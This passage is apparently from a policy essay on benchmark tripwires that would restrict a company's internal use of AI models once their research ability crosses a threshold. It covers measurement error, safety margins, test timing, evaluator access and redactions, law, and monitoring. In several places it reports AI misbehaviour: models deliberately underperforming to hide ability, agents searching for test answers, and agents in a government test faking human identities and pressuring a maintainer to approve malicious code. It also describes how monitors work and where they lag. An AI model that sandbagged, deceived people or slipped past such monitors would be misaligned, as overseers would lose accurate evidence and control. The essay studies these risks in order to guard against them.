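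The curve that METR fits to the results can give a better model a shorter time horizon. It assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, so when a real model occasionally does, the fitted curve becomes flatter. In its March note, METR calculated what would happen if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A ten-hour threshold would have triggered restrictions for the real model but not for the hypothetical one, which was strictly better. METR also found that giving every model the same slope predicted unseen results better than fitting a separate slope to each. A company could avoid this problem by using the shared slope, as long as it chose to do so before it saw the scores.

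The human times contain errors too. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time, and 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four. Cotra notes that long tasks are more likely to have estimated times, so the scale is least accurate for the tasks that measure the best models. These errors probably inflate the best models' horizons, so they are more likely to trigger restrictions too early than too late.

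### The cost of longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November, but somebody has to do each task first to establish how long it takes. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours, counting failed attempts. METR pays at least $50 an hour, according to Lee, so wages would be at least $160,000, or close to $1 million for specialists at $300 an hour.

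Tasks of 32 hours would also be too short almost immediately, because at the current pace the best public models would reach a 32-hour horizon less than a month after METR's November results. Fifty tasks of 160 hours would last longer, but two human attempts at each would take 16,000 hours and cost at least $800,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to spend weeks on one task. On the same trend, models would solve half of the 160-hour tasks in about nine months, so a set that took six months to build would be useful for about three months before that point.

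In March, Cotra wondered whether her colleagues at METR could create new tasks fast enough to measure horizons through the end of the year. Her forecasts show how hard it is to plan a test for future models. In January she predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but after seeing the results for Opus 4.6 she raised this to more than 100. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is much closer to her first forecast. But the tasks had changed by then, so it isn't clear whether she overcorrected or the new test also underestimates horizons.

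Cotra's more basic concern is that a month-long software project, unlike a single bug fix, can usually be split into parts that a team can do in parallel. If every long project were a collection of shorter ones, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task. If it works even partly, a model might need little extra ability to go from 80-hour tasks to ones of several hundred hours, and it would then reach a threshold set there with very little warning. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead, which would describe big projects better, but paying whole teams to establish the times would cost even more.

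Unsolved research problems are a cheaper source of hard tasks because nobody has to measure how long people take to solve them. However, each problem can be used only once, since its solution soon ends up in training data. A model's failure is also hard to interpret when nobody knows how difficult the problem is.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends collecting a larger sample if the confidence interval overlaps the threshold. This is sensible for most tests but doesn't help with a saturated one, because more runs on the same tasks can't measure how a model does on longer tasks. In that case, the company has to treat the model as over the threshold or look for another kind of evidence.

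The other evidence may also leave it unclear whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, for example, included values above and below the company's threshold. After reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the company had already crossed it. So a rule also has to state what happens if further testing doesn't resolve the uncertainty. Otherwise, the company can keep using the model for as long as the evidence is unclear.

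### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

A model's score depends partly on the testers' skill. Before METR runs its main tests, it tries the model on a small practice set, chooses the scaffold that works best and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. Without this work, a low score may reflect poor tools, as Claude Opus 4.5's first result on CORE-Bench partly did.

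How much effort testers need to make depends on who will use the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an association of AI developers, advises testers to match what realistic adversaries could achieve. For internal use, the relevant people are the company's own researchers, who know the model better than any outsider, keep improving its tools and can run thousands of copies at once. A test in which one agent works alone with ordinary software therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do for them.

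The Frontier Model Forum also recommends involving the teams that trained the model and testing a version that refuses fewer requests. It notes that people often find better ways to use a model soon after its release, so developers should leave a safety margin for this or treat a result as valid only for a limited time. The same applies inside a company, where a model that passed in January may have much better tools by June even though its weights haven't changed.

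A model usually scores higher on test material it has seen in training, so this exposure is more likely to cause a false alarm than a miss. But it can cause a miss if it inflates the score used to set the threshold. Suppose a company finds that research sped up alarmingly with a model that scored 70%, and sets its limit there. If that model had seen some of the answers, a later model of equal ability that hadn't seen them might score only 60% and avoid restriction.

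The usual precaution is to keep tasks secret, or to leave out the public ones when calculating the score. Opus 4.6's horizon drops a lot without the public tasks, but that doesn't prove it had seen them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks a few of them happened to suit the model. Opus 4.6 always solved one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Removing suspect tasks also makes a small set smaller and its results noisier.

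A model might also do badly on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team built models that concealed their ability. Detection methods that looked only at behaviour failed to find these models, and harmless quirks in other models led to false accusations. Training on a single correct example of the task brought all of the models up to their full performance. The paper recommends that developers look into using such training in tests of dangerous capabilities. However, an open-ended AI research question has no correct answer to train on, and a model that chose to hold back might respond differently from one that researchers had built to do so.

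Testers can also look at a model's written reasoning. In 2025 METR gave models problems that they could solve only by using a clue. When a model needed to reason to use the clue, its written reasoning almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to notice that it had used it. For GPT-5, METR supplemented its review of the reasoning with a checklist that OpenAI answered about ways the results might be misleading. Both checks require the developer's honest cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a simpler precaution, which is to investigate unexpectedly low scores. A tripwire could include this check, so that a new model that scores well below its predecessor gets more tests instead of automatic approval.

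### How far below the danger level the trigger must sit

Developers' safety policies already allow for some of these problems with a margin, often called a safety buffer. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, companies express this buffer in effective compute or months, then look for a set of test results that would indicate a model is that far from the full threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests, as one example, a limit halfway to the level of human experts. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) adds that testers need tasks both at the critical level and somewhat below it, and that everyone should agree on the threshold while designing the test, before there are any results.

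The size of the margin depends first on how much capability grows before the company acts. Suppose that capability doubles every *T* months, the company tests every *I* months, and it takes *D* months to act on a test. In the worst case, its models pass the trigger the day after a test. The next test comes *I* months later and the restriction *D* months after that. In the meantime, capability has grown by a factor of

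2^((*I* + *D*)/*T*).

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a test every three months and one month to act, the factor is about 2.2. If the company waits for an assessment as long as METR's at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks, *D* is about 2.5 months and the factor rises to 2.9. The factor is lower on average, since a crossing usually happens later in the interval between tests, but a safeguard should also cover a crossing just after a test.

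Measurement error comes on top of this. If the true horizon could be *E* times the measured one, the trigger has to be at

danger level / (2^((*I* + *D*)/*T*) × *E*).

METR's March note puts the uncertainty from the choice of tasks at often a factor of two in each direction. For Mythos Preview, the top of the interval was 3.4 times the reported figure. The table applies both values to an invented danger level of 160 hours:

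| Schedule | Growth before action | Trigger with no error | Trigger if the error is a factor of 2 | Trigger if the error is a factor of 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly tests, two weeks to act | 1.3 times | 120 hours | 60 hours | 35 hours |
| Quarterly tests, one month to act | 2.2 times | 74 hours | 37 hours | 22 hours |
| Quarterly tests, eleven weeks to act | 2.9 times | 55 hours | 28 hours | 16 hours |

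These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows at what time horizon a model's research ability becomes dangerous. In this example, slow and imprecise testing requires a much lower trigger. In the worst combination, the trigger is a tenth of the danger level, and the best public models would already have passed that trigger. With monthly tests and an error of a factor of two, the company could use models with time horizons of up to 60 hours with the same protection.

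The trigger also has to lie within the range that the test can measure. METR considered its old tasks unreliable above 16 hours, so a trigger of 37 hours on that set would have been meaningless. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a formal model of testing to calculate the expected delay between a model becoming too dangerous and the first test that detects it, but this average covers only the cases in which a test does detect it. The average delay can therefore be short even if the tests miss many dangerous models altogether.

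The formula probably understates the margin needed because it assumes a constant doubling time, while the danger is that progress will speed up. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 to 1.8 months, the growth factor for quarterly tests would be squared, from 2.2 to 4.7, and the trigger in the middle of the table would drop from 37 hours to 17. A company that bases its margin on last year's trend could therefore have too small a margin if progress accelerates.

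Capability also grows in jumps, with each new model. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its measured horizon was 2.5 times as long. Smooth growth at today's rate would have made it 1.6 times as long. Some of the difference may be noise, but a safety margin should be at least as large as a typical step between models.

A factor of two may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, so a model could go from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that flat stretch, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. This supports using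 multiples for the margin at today's horizons, but the data barely extend to the task lengths at which a company would set its trigger. If there is a second flat stretch, as Cotra's argument about divisible projects implies, a model could cross the whole margin in one step.

Multiplying every possible error together would be too cautious. Two independent errors of a factor of two combine to a factor of about 2.7 rather than four, because both are unlikely to be large in the same direction at once. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance don't offset each other this way, because both can only make a model look less capable than it is. A company should therefore estimate them separately and allow for them in full.

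### False alarms and misses

A lower trigger catches more dangerous models but also restricts more safe ones. If *p* is the probability that a model is above the danger level, given its test result, restricting it costs less on average than using it when

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of one unit, for example three months without a useful model, and a miss causes a loss of 20. If there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 2 units from using it and 0.9 from restricting it, so the company should restrict it. The break-even probability is 1/21, or slightly less than 5%, which means that restricting is the better choice even for a model that is 95% likely to be safe.

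The rule can also replace the arbitrary 95% interval in the margin. This example keeps the danger level of 160 hours and assumes an error of a factor of two, distributed as a bell curve on a scale of doublings, with no growth between tests for now. The trigger then belongs at a measured horizon of about 89 hours, where the chance that the true horizon exceeds 160 hours reaches 5%. If a miss is ten times worse, at 200 units instead of 20, the trigger falls only to about 64 hours. If a miss stays at 20 units but the error grows to a factor of 3.4, the trigger falls to about 56 hours. In this example, a more precise test therefore matters as much as a tenfold disagreement about how bad a miss would be, and people who disagree about the danger can still cooperate on better tests.

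The losses from false alarms and misses are much harder to estimate than the test error. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for limits that all developers would share, derives thresholds for the misuse of AI from expected harm, but for automated AI research it proposes a simpler rule based on how much AI progress has sped up. The company bears most of the losses from a false alarm, while a miss could harm everyone. If the company considers only its own losses, it will set the trigger too high for the public.

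False alarms will be common if dangerous models are rare. If five out of 100 models are dangerous, a test that flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones will raise about 24 alarms, 19 of them false. Managers may stop taking alarms seriously after a run of false ones.

Following up an automatic test with a more thorough assessment reduces this problem. If only the second result leads to a lasting restriction, most false alarms interrupt use of the model for a couple of weeks rather than months. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach, in which developers send more models for further assessment than strictly necessary because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. But if staff keep using the model during the second stage, that stage only adds to *D*.

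### When to test

A company can test on fixed dates, at each step of training compute, or before each new internal use:

| Schedule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates, such as every month | Outsiders can easily check that the company keeps to it | Staff can use a new model for weeks before the next test |
| Each step of training compute | Can give a warning during training, before anyone uses the model | Misses improvements that need little compute |
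| Before each new internal use | Staff never start using an untested model | The company decides what counts as new |

Testing on fixed dates is simple, and it catches improvements in tools and prompts that make an old model more capable. Its weakness is that the safety margin has to cover the full interval *I*, as in the margin formula. A company could also release a model to its staff just after one test and use it for almost three months before the next.

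Compute steps follow the training process instead of the calendar. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends compute as a practical proxy for risk because regulators can measure it. The paper acknowledges that the limits must change quickly because developers need ever less compute to reach the same ability. It adds that capability tests could inform these changes only with a substantial safety margin.

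How often a company tests depends heavily on whether it measures training compute or effective compute, which also counts algorithmic improvements. At the growth rates in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a company that tests at every fourfold increase in training compute would test about every 15 months. If time horizons kept doubling at their current rate, they would grow more than eighteenfold between tests. With effective compute, the company would test about every seven and a half months, or every four months if the pace of progress doubled. Unlike fixed dates, effective compute makes testing more frequent when progress speeds up, but it requires an uncertain estimate of how much algorithms have improved.

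The Frontier Model Forum describes a cruder use of compute, in which models below a compute threshold skip the full assessment unless they are specialised in a risky field. This exception is essential for AI research, because a modest model that a company trained specifically to improve its training software could matter more than a large general one. The Forum also cautions that a finished model's abilities are difficult to predict from an early stage of training. Tests at set increases in compute are therefore better as a warning to prepare for a full assessment than as a replacement for it.

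Testing before each new internal use fits the risk best. The Forum notes that dangers from unskilled outsiders mostly arise once a model is widely available, so developers can test for these close to release. A model that can act on its own may cause harm earlier, even in a controlled setting. If no one may use a model until it has passed, capability gains between tests no longer expose the company to risk, and the safety margin only has to cover measurement error and any improvement after the test. This delays every model. The Forum estimates that automatic tests take days, and that closer assessments of models near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks.

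Defining a new use is difficult. Google DeepMind's framework requires a risk assessment for a model's first external deployment and when a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It also has alert thresholds that should warn if a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework only 10% for testing frequency. The company didn't explain the size of its safety buffer, and a rule that depends on noticing a jump in capability may take effect only after the model's capabilities have exceeded its safeguards. The paper supports regular, frequent testing.

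A workable schedule would combine the methods. Each new set of weights would go through an automatic test before staff get access, and a score above the trigger or suspiciously low would lead to a full assessment. Monthly retests would account for improvements in tools, and an unusual rise in effective compute or fall in pretraining loss would bring the next assessment forward. New permissions and much larger numbers of agents should also count as new uses, because a model that passed as one assistant on a researcher's laptop might not pass as 10,000 agents with access to the company's training code.

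## Who runs the tests and what the public sees

A test before each new internal use protects the public only if people outside the company can learn the result and judge whether to believe it. That depends on who runs the test and how much they publish. Companies have so far agreed to most outside testing voluntarily, on terms they could withdraw.

### What "public" can mean

A benchmark can be public in several ways, and each lets outsiders check something different:

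| What is public | What outsiders can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Run the test themselves and find mistakes in it | The answers get into training data |
| The scores | Compare models and follow the trend | A score alone doesn't show whether the test was any good |
| The methods | Judge whether the test was fair | Companies learn what to tune their models for |
| A verdict on secret evidence | Learn what a better-informed evaluator concluded | They have to trust the evaluator |

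METR's time horizon work combines published scores and methods with mostly secret tasks.

Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders check them, which is how researchers could count the faulty questions in MMLU. But public tasks also lose their value quickly. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. An agent with internet access can also look for the answers during the test, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. Replacing spoiled tasks is expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on unpublished software flaws, and its chief executive told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

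When tasks are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the problems are realistic or the marking is correct. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing tasks after retiring them. Before the test, it could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the task files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. When it later releases the tasks, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that it did not swap them after seeing the scores.

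Detailed results can help competitors much more than a single score can. A record of which training changes produced which gains would save them months of experiments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the risk of helping competitors as one reason for secrecy, with information on computing power and training as examples. The other reason is that some safety information could help malicious actors.

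### Why a leaderboard of released models is too late

Most public rankings list only models that the public can use. Suppose a company's staff use each new model for four months before its release, and time horizons double every 3.6 months. The newest internal model then has a time horizon about 2.2 times as long as that of the newest public one. When a 60-hour horizon first appears on the leaderboard, staff may already have a model with a 130-hour horizon. Models that the company never releases don't appear at all, as with the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

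A tripwire tied to the leaderboard would also give companies a reason to release less. A company could keep its best research model internal, so that its leaderboard score stayed below the threshold, and use the model without restriction.

A useful public table would therefore have to list internal models, perhaps under code names, with their scores and the dates when staff got access. Anthropic gave METR such dates for its assessment, so companies have the information. To serve as a tripwire, the scores would have to appear before staff got access, since a table published months later would only record what had already happened.

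### Developers, invited evaluators and governments

The developer can test earliest and most thoroughly. It has every version of the model, the best tools for using it and staff who know its weaknesses, and it doesn't have to share confidential information with outsiders. But it also loses the most if the result is bad, and outsiders can't see tests that it ran and chose not to report.

Invited evaluators have less reason to want a particular result, but they depend on the developer for access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides this access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access to the model, evaluators send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the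 probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to train the model further.

These differences affect whether an evaluator can detect a model that deliberately underperforms. Further training was the method that worked in the sandbagging exercise, and it isn't possible with black-box access. Knowing the developer's own results also helps, because an evaluator who gets much lower scores can investigate why.

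Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's government-funded AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks. Testers also often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. These limits are a particular problem for tests of research ability, because each task can take a model many hours and a reliable estimate requires several runs.

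Broader access also creates more opportunities for leaks. An evaluator that works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and attackers could target the evaluator instead of the company. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage such risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms on the company's premises and confidentiality agreements.

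Governments don't depend on AI companies for income, and they can handle classified information. Unlike private evaluators, they can also require access by law. But AISI, like private evaluators, has had to work within short testing windows. The tests themselves can also be dangerous, even when a government runs them. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an AISI security test in which agents created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. According to Bot Mutiny, the model was Claude Mythos 5, and it pressured a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

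If its country's companies are ahead, a government might also treat a high score as a national asset and keep it secret. Government testers could therefore enforce a threshold more effectively than METR can, but tell the public less.

### The price of voluntary access

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." He attributed the short testing windows and limited access to this.

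In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risk that agents inside a company might start running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. No company had the right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

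However, any of the four companies could have left the pilot before approving the use of its information, without readers ever knowing. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR explicitly mentioned a removal only if it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it pushed back on relatively few redactions because it needs good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, whereas a public benchmark is designed to rank them. An evaluator that needs the companies' goodwill would find such a benchmark hard to sustain.

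The strongest criticism comes from SE Gyges (2026). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably bar METR from the work. During the acceleration assessment, one member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job. According to Bot Mutiny, this person was offered the job and declined, and a colleague without the conflict of interest reviewed the work.

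Despite these ties, METR has published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid, such as its judgement that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold. In August 2026 METR announced funding commitments of around $71 million, so it doesn't need the companies' money, although they let it use their models for free. The criticism about METR's authority is harder to answer, because an AI company can end its access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove these supervisors.

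### What evaluators may publish

The terms of METR's work have varied a great deal, even within a few months at one company. OpenAI's arrangement of November 2026 adds another variant:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | No approval of the report, but redactions and a silent exit |
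| METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The model for ten business days, company data and an interview | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
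| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced in November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

A company's right to veto a review can shape it even if the company never uses that right. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made only minor wording changes and clarifications during its review, leaving their conclusions unchanged. Readers know this because METR disclosed it. If Anthropic had blocked publication, readers might never have learned that the review existed.

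Under new terms announced on October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Six people may learn a lot from reading internal documents, but another team could judge the same documents differently, whereas benchmark results are easier to compare.

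OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, subject to the limits in the table. Having several assessors makes it harder for a company to rely on one friendly reviewer, but if the work is divided among them, nobody might be responsible for testing research ability. Delays are a bigger problem for a tripwire than for an ordinary research report. At the current pace, time horizons grow by almost half in two months, so a warning two months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

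### The redacted evidence on acceleration

METR's November assessment of Anthropic's pace shows that the public may learn little even when evaluators see a lot. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

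METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it.

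Anthropic said it redacted the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he defended them for the same reason and added that the missing details had commercial value. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa objects that outsiders get so little of the evidence and get it so late. If a model is helping to build its successor, oversight would have to happen before disclosure.

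Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because a report from which every competitor could learn to double its pace would worsen the problem the tripwire is supposed to address. But the reason applies more strongly to methods than to rates. A competitor that learns how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms became still has to find out how to match the gain. The public needs that figure and its margin of error, but not the methods, to judge whether the company has crossed a threshold. OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses even though this helped competitors, so a company can release such figures if it wants to.

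Outsiders also have difficulty telling a necessary redaction from a convenient one. METR (2026) reviewed a report in March 2026 on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work. METR had the unredacted version, and assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. A tripwire could require this kind of assessment for every redaction, and could also require a second evaluator or a government office to read the full evidence. Anthropic could also release redacted figures after a year or so, when they would be less useful to competitors. That would be too late to affect the original decision, but it would show whether the evaluators had been right.

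### What the law requires

Neither California, New York nor the European Union sets a level of AI research ability at which a company must stop using a model internally. Their laws mostly require companies to assess risks and disclose some of what they find.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how they handle the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic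 risk from internal use.

The public doesn't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The law treats a risk as catastrophic, roughly, only if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, serious crime or loss of control. Doubling a company's pace of research doesn't by itself meet that definition, so the law doesn't require the company to measure or report the acceleration.

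New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and both require companies to publish a framework. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies.

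The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the market. Its preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. A model that only helps its developer's researchers may therefore not be covered by the Act. One could argue that a model used to build the company's next product is essential to that product, but a tripwire shouldn't depend on how a court would rule on this.

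Makers of the most powerful models that reach the EU market must assess serious risks from development as well as from use. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including how they have used it to develop or evaluate other models. This information would be very useful for a tripwire on research ability, but the report is due only when the model goes on sale.

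The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update, while a large step in capability would need grey-box access and substantial information. They suggest white-box access when a decision to deploy a model depends on the evaluation, as it would with a tripwire.

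### Opening the evidence or the models

METR wants outside assessments of companies' internal AI use to become regular throughout the industry. Its four-company pilot offers a model because it examined whole companies and was designed to be repeated on a schedule instead of before each release. METR's website also features a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks, the risks that people lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems.

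In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible, not just their verdicts. Cotra writes that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, so outside investigators should produce new evidence instead of checking claims. Publication lets companies learn safety methods from each other and brings in scientists who gain less from fast progress than the companies' employees do. It also lets readers judge the evaluators. They would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they could disagree with its interpretation. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

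METR raised objections to disclosure in a preliminary 2025 paper on what companies should share. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR argued that developers might avoid looking for risks they would have to report, and that competitors might learn too much. METR suggested giving some information only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. A fixed testing schedule would weaken the first objection, since a company could no longer avoid a bad result by skipping the test. But the company could still make little effort to get the model's best performance.

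Another proposal, internal model transparency, would require a company to offer a model to researchers at competing companies once its own staff could use it. If a company had an internal model that wrote far better training code than any public one, its competitors could use that model too, so the company would gain much less of a lead from automating research and would have less reason to hurry. If the rule also covered independent testers, they could run a benchmark as soon as staff got access. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because a regulator would only have to confirm that outsiders were getting the same model as the staff.

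A company might serve outsiders a weakened version or charge an absurd price. Coding models earn a lot of money, so companies would still want to build them. The rule would probably speed up the whole field in the short run, because companies that had fallen behind could catch up. It would also work against a tripwire, because it would spread a dangerous model to more research teams instead of withholding it. Giving access only to independent testers would preserve most of the safety benefit, but companies would keep their competitive advantage.

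The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes much further in its Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. According to *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), the plan would let everyone see anything that an AI researcher could see and run any experiment that a researcher could run. Secret internal progress and commercial leads based on secret methods would then be nearly impossible. The plan therefore needs an international agreement, whereas a single country could require companies to admit testers.

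### What publicity gains and costs

Outside readers have already improved the rules and measurements that a tripwire would use. Readers of Anthropic's policy noticed that its reference to a doubling of progress could mean two things, and the company then specified one of them. METR found the faults in Anthropic's staff survey after obtaining the questions. Both needed the exact wording to find these problems, and a statement saying only that the company had not crossed its threshold would not have included it.

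Publishing a result also makes it harder to ignore. If a company's limit is 70% and everyone knows that its new model scored 74%, its leaders have to explain to employees, customers and regulators why staff are still using the model. If only the leaders know the score, they can postpone the decision without having to explain the delay.

But a high score on AI research is also good advertising. It attracts customers who want coding agents, investors who expect faster progress and researchers who want the best tools. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. The finding that its models were improving about twice as fast could both alarm regulators and please investors. Competitors may treat such a finding as a reason to speed up, especially if they think they will soon be unable to catch the leader.

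A company could limit this by publishing only whether a model was below, near or above the trigger, and giving the exact score to evaluators and regulators. These categories are less useful for marketing, but they can also mislead, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" did when its private estimate was just below two. The company would therefore also have to publish the margin of error and say whether the true value could plausibly be above the trigger. It could release the exact scores some months later, when they would be much less useful for advertising but would still let outsiders check the earlier decision.

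## Restricting internal use once a threshold is crossed

Once a company accepts that a model has crossed the threshold, it has to decide how strictly to respond. It could monitor the model more closely, or it could halt the training of new models. Stricter responses remove more of the risk but disrupt the company's work more. Outsiders can check some responses far more easily than others.

### Six possible restrictions

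| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves open | What an outsider would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Harmful actions that the monitor recognises in time | All of the acceleration | Whether the monitor catches bad actions that testers plant |
| Fewer users | Careless use and some leaks | Acceleration, if the research teams keep access | Access lists and login records |
| No use for AI R&D, except safety research | The model's direct help with its successor | Capability work under a safety label, other internal use, theft | A sample of prompts and agents' logs |
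| A cap on compute for AI R&D | Large experiments and very large teams of agents | Better use of the compute that remains | Records of what each group of computers ran |
| No internal use | All staff work with the model | Dangerous tests, theft, research with older models | Whether the model ran only in tests |
| A halt to training | New models | Use of existing models, with ever better tools | Records of training runs |

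Nearly all of these checks require someone inside the company. Outsiders can tell from electricity use that a data centre is busy, but chips training a model look much like chips answering customers' questions.

Monitoring is the least disruptive option because research continues at almost full speed. In the system that OpenAI described in August 2026, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A harmful run could therefore continue for about an hour, which is a long time for an agent breaking into another company's servers.

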